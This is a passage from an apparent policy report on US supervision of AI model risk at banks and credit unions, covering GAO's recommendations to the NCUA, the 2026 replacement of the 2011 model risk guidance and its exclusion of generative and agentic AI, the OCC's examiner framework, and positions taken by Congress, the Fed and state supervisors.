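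Three private organisations also told GAO they feared that examiners who lacked experience with AI would burden firms with unwarranted examinations or supervisory actions. An inexperienced examiner could just as well make the opposite mistake and accept a weak validation because it looks technical.

### The recommendations on credit unions

The report's one new recommendation went to the chair of the NCUA. GAO asked the agency to update its guidance on model risk so that it covers "a broader variety of models used by credit unions" and provides "additional details on key aspects of effective model risk management".

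The NCUA's guidance is part of its manual for examiners, which it had last updated in October 2016. The guidance covers only models of interest rate risk, which estimate how a change in rates would affect a credit union's finances. These were historically the models credit unions used most. NCUA officials told GAO that, by the time of the audit, credit unions were increasingly using models for most kinds of financial decision, including loan underwriting and fraud detection. The NCUA had sent one credit union a letter over an AI-driven programme that approved loans instantly without steps such as verifying income.

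The NCUA's guidance was brief even on interest rate models. It did not cover how to select a model or how often to review policies, and it gave few examples of good practice. GAO found the guidance too limited to compare meaningfully with the NIST framework, so it used the NCUA's strategic plan as the standard instead. GAO's test could therefore identify plainly inadequate guidance, but it is less clear whether it could have identified subtler faults in the banking agencies' guidance.

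The NCUA's manual did refer examiners to the banking agencies' 2011 guidance, which they could treat as best practice but did not have to follow. The trade group America's Credit Unions argued in *GAO report finds NCUA lacks tools to aid AI oversight* that this guidance could plausibly apply to most current uses of AI. But the NCUA was relying on guidance that other agencies could withdraw, as they did in April 2026.

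GAO also repeated its 2015 request that Congress consider giving the NCUA authority to examine the technology companies that serve credit unions. The Fed, OCC and FDIC can examine certain services an outside company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. The NCUA's similar power expired at the end of 2001, and GAO first called for its return in 2003. Congress had not acted by February 2025.

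AI makes this gap more important because credit unions typically can't afford to build their own systems, so they buy models for loan decisions, stress tests and customer support. If hundreds of credit unions bought the same faulty loan model, the NCUA would have to address the problem through each credit union separately, and each might know little about how the model works.

### The NCUA's response

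The NCUA generally agreed with the recommendation on model guidance but responded cautiously. Kyle Hauptman, then its chairman, wrote that the agency would review current practices and "provide information and clarity to examiners and credit unions", according to America's Credit Unions. As part of the review, the agency would consider "any possible benefit" of giving credit unions information similar to what the other regulators provide. GAO replied that a review was consistent with its intent but that the NCUA should still update the guidance.

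Hauptman was sceptical about examining vendors and warned of "risks to increasing the NCUA's power over vendors", including, in GAO's summary, fewer or worse services for credit unions. The concern is reasonable, since a small vendor might stop serving credit unions if examinations cost it more than the business is worth. But banks' vendors already face such examinations, and the report contains no evidence that they have left the market as a result. The chairman's own staff seem to have disagreed with him, since NCUA officials had told the auditors that the lack of this power was one reason they considered the agency's existing authority insufficient. America's Credit Unions, whose members buy these services, also opposes the new power.

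In July 2025, two months after the report, NCUA staff briefed the agency's board on AI. The agency had concluded that guidance tailored to specific uses of AI would be more effective, and that any new requirements would go through formal rulemaking, according to CU Times (2025). Tailored guidance can be more concrete, and a small credit union may find a page on loan-approval models easier to apply than general principles. But the NCUA's existing guidance is already tailored to one use, and the gap arose because the agency did not update it as credit unions found new uses for models.

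The NCUA produced a web page of resources on AI. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *NCUA Issues Updated AI Resource Hub* (2026) describes it as a set of tools that creates no new requirements. The page directs credit unions to NIST's materials for governance and to the NCUA's older letters about third parties for vendors. In March 2026, GAO wrote that the page could help credit unions adopt AI but did not provide detailed guidance on model risk covering a broad variety of models. GAO kept the recommendation open.

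The NCUA does not appear to have closed the gap since then. Its list of news and guidance published between April and 25 November 2026 has no item on model risk, but it includes a long series of deregulation proposals, which had reached a fourteenth round by November. Williams (2026), in *Warren says NCUA deregulation weakens credit unions*, reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren objected in June to the agency's efforts to roll back 31 rules without a board quorum. John Crews became chairman in August. An agency that is removing rules may be reluctant to issue long new guidance, even if it is nonbinding.

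### The September 2026 proposal on vendors

On 11 September 2026 the Fed, OCC, FDIC and NCUA jointly proposed new guidance on managing the risks of outside suppliers. It would replace guidance that the three banking agencies issued in 2023 without the NCUA. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the agencies want to move away from "overly broad, process-driven approaches" and focus on material financial risks and violations of law.

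The proposal is less detailed than the 2023 guidance and leaves more to a firm's own judgment. It omits the earlier lists of factors to consider when negotiating a contract or monitoring a supplier, and a firm could decide not to keep an extensive inventory of low-risk suppliers. The agencies acknowledge that a newer technology company may have a short track record or be unable to share some of the information a bank requests. The bank could decide that other factors make up for this, and examiners would take its "reasonable judgment" into account. Banks could also work together to assess suppliers.

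Suppose a credit union wants to buy a loan-approval model from a young company that won't disclose its training data. Under the proposal, the credit union might decide that good results from testing the model on the credit union's past loans make up for the missing information. If a bank bought the same model, its regulator could generally examine the company's work for the bank. The NCUA would still have to rely on what the credit union could find out, because it can't examine the company unless Congress gives it that power.

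The proposal would therefore give credit unions the same advice on vendors that banks get, but it would not meet either of GAO's requests. It covers choosing and overseeing vendors, so credit unions would still lack detailed NCUA guidance on validating models. It does show that the NCUA can adopt a text jointly with the banking agencies, which would be one fairly easy way to fill the gap on model risk.

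The agencies have extended the comment period from 16 November to 16 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Once the guidance is final, the NCUA plans to rescind its existing guidance on third parties and review related documents. The Fed has also extended the comment period on a separate guide, for the traditional community banks it supervises, to 16 December.

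## The 2026 replacement and the questions from Congress and the states

The guidance that replaced the 2011 text is about 12 pages, down from 21, and leaves much more to each bank's judgment. It still covers machine-learning credit models, but not the chatbots and agents that researchers had found hardest to validate. Since April 2026, people outside the Fed have argued about whether other forms of supervision are enough for those systems.

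### The text of the 2026 guidance

The 2011 guidance applied to every bank the Fed supervised. According to the Fed's covering letter, the agencies expect its 2026 replacement to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The replacement generally leaves out smaller banks, unless they rely on many complex models or do business beyond traditional community banking.

The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model to a "complex" quantitative method that relies on statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. They added the word "complex" and removed mathematical theories from the list. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind it. It still covers a machine-learning model that scores loan applicants.

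Model risk has a narrower meaning too. The agencies now define it as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", so a model that misleads customers seems to matter under this guidance only as far as it costs the bank money. (Consumer protection and fair lending laws apply regardless.)

How much checking a model needs depends largely on its materiality, which combines its purpose and its exposure (how much the bank's decisions depend on it). Suppose a bank uses one model to approve $4 billion of personal loans and another to predict how many tellers each branch needs. The loan model needs rigorous validation. If the bank decides that the staffing model is immaterial, it may only have to keep track of it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

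This saves effort where little is at stake, but it worsens an existing problem. The OCC had already found that some large banks rated their AI models as low risk, which let them check those models less often, and such banks might now hardly check them at all.

The agencies also loosened validation. They dropped the minimum of one review a year and let the timing vary with the model. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete if it considers suitable controls, such as limits on use. Reviewers still need enough independence to be objective, but the Federal Reserve and OCC now give more weight to the rigour of a review than to the reviewers' place in the organisation.

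The agencies now accept that, for some models, measures of interpretability or comparison with other models may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind them. This partly answers the researchers who doubted that anyone could judge the conceptual soundness of an opaque model. It allows for tools such as SHAP, but the agencies set no standard for how reliable an explanation has to be.

The most quoted sentence in the 2026 guidance is probably the one stating that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". This changes less than it appears to, because the Fed's 2021 rule already barred examiners from issuing a formal notice for failure to follow guidance. Under a footnote, supervisors can also still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. Examiners can therefore still object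 to poor validation, but they have less detail to cite as an example of good practice.

### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

In another footnote, the agencies describe generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and exclude both from the guidance, which still covers other AI models. They add that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover.

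Michelle Bowman, the Fed's Vice Chair for Supervision, explained the decision in remarks published two weeks later, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026). She argued that supervisors had over time applied the old guidance in unintended ways and that novel technologies may need a different approach. She expected other risk management and governance practices to support the adoption of generative and agentic AI. This is a noticeable shift, since Fed officials had told GAO that existing guidance generally applied whether or not a bank used AI.

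The boundary may be awkward in practice because one decision can involve both kinds of AI. For example, a language model might extract an applicant's monthly income from bank statements, and a conventional scoring model might then use that figure. The guidance covers the scoring model, including the quality of its inputs, but not the language model that produced one of them. If the language model mistakes a one-off bonus for salary, validators may find an error in the score that originated in a model the guidance does not cover.

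The agencies also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, but they do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026. Their previous request, in 2021, never led to guidance specific to AI.

### The effect on GAO's finding

GAO's favourable finding of May 2025 was about a document that is no longer in force. The three agencies now have no model risk guidance for generative or agentic AI that an auditor could compare with the NIST framework, and little meant for banks with $30 billion in assets or less.

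The finding may still partly hold for other AI models at large banks. The new guidance keeps validation, ongoing monitoring, the model inventory and independent challenge, but covers several of them briefly. For example, it replaces the earlier standard for how detailed documentation should be with a short paragraph on why documentation helps. Repeating GAO's comparison with the new guidance would probably change some "yes" scores to "partial", but outsiders can't estimate how many without the original scores.

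### Whether the exclusion leaves a gap

Critics and defenders of the exclusion agree on more than their headlines suggest. Both think that the 2011 approach fitted language models badly.

*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, accepts that rigid use of the old guidance was slowing thoughtful adoption, but objects that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it. Under the old guidance, each model had an owner and an independent validator. When several agents work on one process, each passes its output to the next, so a mistake can spread before anyone can tell which agent made it. The article also warns that since January 2026 insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies, so a bank may bear losses it assumed were insured.

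The article's legal argument is weaker. It argues that the 2011 guidance carried full supervisory force, whatever its label, because GAO concluded that the guidance was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. But the Act uses that word broadly, to decide which documents an agency must send to Congress, and being a rule in that sense doesn't make guidance enforceable.

American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026) argues instead that the agencies left these tools out because any fixed framework would soon be out of date, and that banks' other duties continue. The article also warns that not using AI has risks. Anthropic's Mythos model can find software vulnerabilities at machine speed, and a bank that waits for conventional validation before deploying similar defences may be less safe.

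That is a good argument for flexible guidance but a weaker one for having no guidance. The agencies could have listed a few questions for banks to answer about any agent, such as who can stop it, without prescribing a method of validation. Even the Consumer Bankers Association, which represents banks, considers many of the old principles a good starting point. It suggests that continuous monitoring and automatic cut-offs could make up for less certainty before launch.

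*Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that recent federal guidance stopped short of rules, but that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. Patrick Harker, a Wharton professor, was president of the Philadelphia Fed from 2015 to 2025. The law supports him to a degree, since examiners can act against an unsafe practice whatever technology the bank uses. It is less clear whether they will do so consistently, because two examiners with no common text may reach different conclusions about the same AI agent, and the bank can't easily predict either one.

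### Bowman's case for a lighter touch

In *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence* (Bowman, 2026), Bowman told a Financial Stability Board event on 7 July that lower-risk uses of AI should receive lighter supervision and regulation. She said a bank should be specific about how it uses AI and whether the use is material to its business or its legal obligations, and that the answer should determine how strict the controls are. She also argued that practices suited to a large bank with complex AI are not appropriate for a small bank with simple uses.

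A week later, in *Responsible innovation and financial inclusion* (Bowman, 2026), she said supervisors should set clear expectations and "not micromanage individual business decisions". She also said AI might help banks lend to people with little credit history but enough cash flow to repay. But she did not put credit decisions in the low-risk group, and she acknowledged that they pose greater legal compliance challenges than other uses.

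On 29 September she turned to cyberattacks. She said bank boards and managers should be active in preventing them, and supervisors should tailor their oversight to a bank's size and complexity (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). She asked banks to start with basics such as current system inventories, strong log-in checks and prompt patching (Bao, 2026, in Chinese for Wallstreetcn). She added that this work can heavily burden community banks, which is one reason the Fed keeps adjusting its technology examinations.

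Her general principle is hard to dispute, since an examiner who spends a week on a meeting-notes tool has less time for the loan models. But someone has to decide which uses are low-risk, and the bank usually decides first. Uses also change. Employees may adopt a tool for internal drafts and, six months later, paste its text into customer letters without telling risk management.

### What examiners were asking

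Examiners kept asking about generative and agentic AI after the agencies excluded it from the guidance. By June 2026 the Fed and OCC had made AI a regular topic in routine examinations, and every bank review included some discussion of it, according to Tolomia (2026), which cites a Reuters story based on three people with knowledge of the matter. Examiners asked about higher-risk functions such as lending, customer verification and sanctions screening. They were mainly gathering facts and did not require particular practices.

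This goes further than the more selective approach that Fed officials had described to GAO.

By October, three US regulators, including the Fed, were asking banks more pointed questions about advanced AI models, according to a Reuters story by Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*. The regulators asked whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

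Both stories rely on anonymous sources, and neither shows what examiners did with the answers. In the other direction, Bao cites a Bloomberg report that regulators had paused some cybersecurity examinations to give banks time to deal with threats that the latest AI models had exposed. An agency can ask more questions while inspecting less, so the reports are compatible, but they make it hard to judge whether supervision as a whole became stricter.

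### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC was the first of the three agencies to publish something on the excluded systems. On 4 November 2026 it issued *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a framework for its examiners. Federal documents have used the title's term for AI since an executive order that autumn. The OCC says the framework applies more to generative and agentic AI, because the April guidance already covers other AI models.

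It has 16 components, including permitted use, human oversight, testing, vendors and recovery from failures. The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. A bank may classify its AI systems by those consequences, by how much authority they have and by how closely people supervise them, instead of by technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

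The April guidance treats complexity as a source of risk and excludes much software that follows fixed rules. The OCC's approach fits AI agents better, because what an agent is allowed to do often matters more than how it works.

The customer-service agent from the earlier example can refund late fees of up to $40. Each refund is small and easy to reverse, but the agent may make thousands. An examiner could ask what data and systems it can reach, who is accountable for it, and whether the bank has tested a way to suspend it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework also distinguishes two kinds of human control. A human "in the loop" approves an action before it happens, while a human "on the loop" monitors the system and can step in. The bank might keep a human on the loop for refunds and in the loop for anything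 involving a customer's credit limit.

The OCC says its framework does not set expectations for banks. Banks need not assess themselves against it, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports, and examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. A sensible compliance officer will still read the document as a list of likely questions and prepare answers. Morrison Foerster points out that it gives insight into what examiners may consider.

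The OCC's new limits on formal notices make it less clear what an examiner can do about a bad answer. If a bank has never tested its agent's off switch but has broken no law and lost no money, the examiner would have to show that material financial harm is likely.

The Fed does not appear to have published an equivalent, though its internal AI documents that GAO mentioned may cover similar topics. A banking group with a national bank and a Fed-supervised parent can therefore read the questions that the national bank's regulator may ask about its AI agents, but has to guess what the Fed may ask.

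### The questions from Congress

Members of Congress first asked about discrimination. In June 2019 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Doug Jones, both Democrats, wrote to the Fed, OCC, FDIC and CFPB to ask what they were doing to identify and combat lending discrimination by firms that use algorithms to decide who gets credit. Two years later the agencies included five questions on fair lending in their own request for information.

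A bipartisan House task force on AI took a broader view in its December 2024 report. It favoured a principles-based approach to AI in finance and wanted regulators to gain more expertise. It also wanted to keep existing consumer protections and avoid rules that would stop small firms from adopting AI.

Expertise became a more pressing issue in November 2025, when Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote about reported plans to cut the Fed's supervision staff by 30 per cent. The reported cuts applied to the Board's division in Washington. Most examiners work for the regional Reserve Banks, so the cuts did not mean 30 per cent fewer examiners, but the Board's staff write the guidance and coordinate the examinations. GAO had already asked the Fed to work out which technology skills it needed, and a large cut made before that work is complete could easily remove people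 who have those skills.

In June 2026 Warren wrote to the Treasury about cyberattacks that use AI. The government was already discussing the subject. Bowman had described an April meeting where the Treasury secretary and the Fed chair discussed Mythos with the largest banks.

On 23 October, ten days before the OCC and FDIC's new standard took effect, Warren called on regulators to drop limits on supervisory criticism. Her concern is especially strong for AI, where weak validation or a missing cut-off may cause no loss for years and then a large one. Supporters of the limits can reply that examiners used to issue too many notices about paperwork, and that a bank with 40 notices may neglect the two that matter. Both arguments could be right, and a standard that gave explicit weight to unlikely but severe failures would address much of Warren's concern without bringing back the paperwork notices.

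Republicans in Congress have mostly worried that regulators will keep banks from using AI well. At House Financial Services Committee hearings in 2025, they generally preferred to apply existing, technology-neutral law before writing new rules. French Hill, the committee's Republican chairman, introduced the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act that July with Democratic co-sponsors, and Republican senator Mike Rounds led a companion bill. Under the bills, each financial regulator, including the Fed, would set up a programme in which firms could apply to test AI projects. A firm would propose another way to meet the aims of a rule that blocked its project.

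Researchers had also found that uncertainty about regulators' expectations held lenders back, which strengthens the case for supervised tests. The tests could also produce evidence about how AI performs on real customers, which has been scarce. The main objection is that those customers would bear some of the risk if an alternative safeguard failed. That risk would depend largely on how small the tests were and whether firms had to compensate people they harmed.

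### The states

In September 2026, state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system (Pape, 2026). Federal banking agencies had excluded agentic AI from their guidance that year, and the attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach. They can sue companies that break state consumer protection laws, but they can only urge changes to federal guidance.

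State bank supervisors have more direct influence, because they examine banks themselves. Their umbrella group published an AI playbook that same month, with questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks by number, but their share of banking assets is much smaller because several of the largest banks have national charters.

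The playbook is most useful for banks below the $30 billion mark, where federal guidance is thinnest, and many state-chartered banks are well below it. It may also help some banks that the Fed supervises. A state-chartered bank that has joined the Federal Reserve System is supervised by both its state and the Fed, so its managers can now use the state's published questions to prepare for an AI examination, whatever the Fed's examiners ask.
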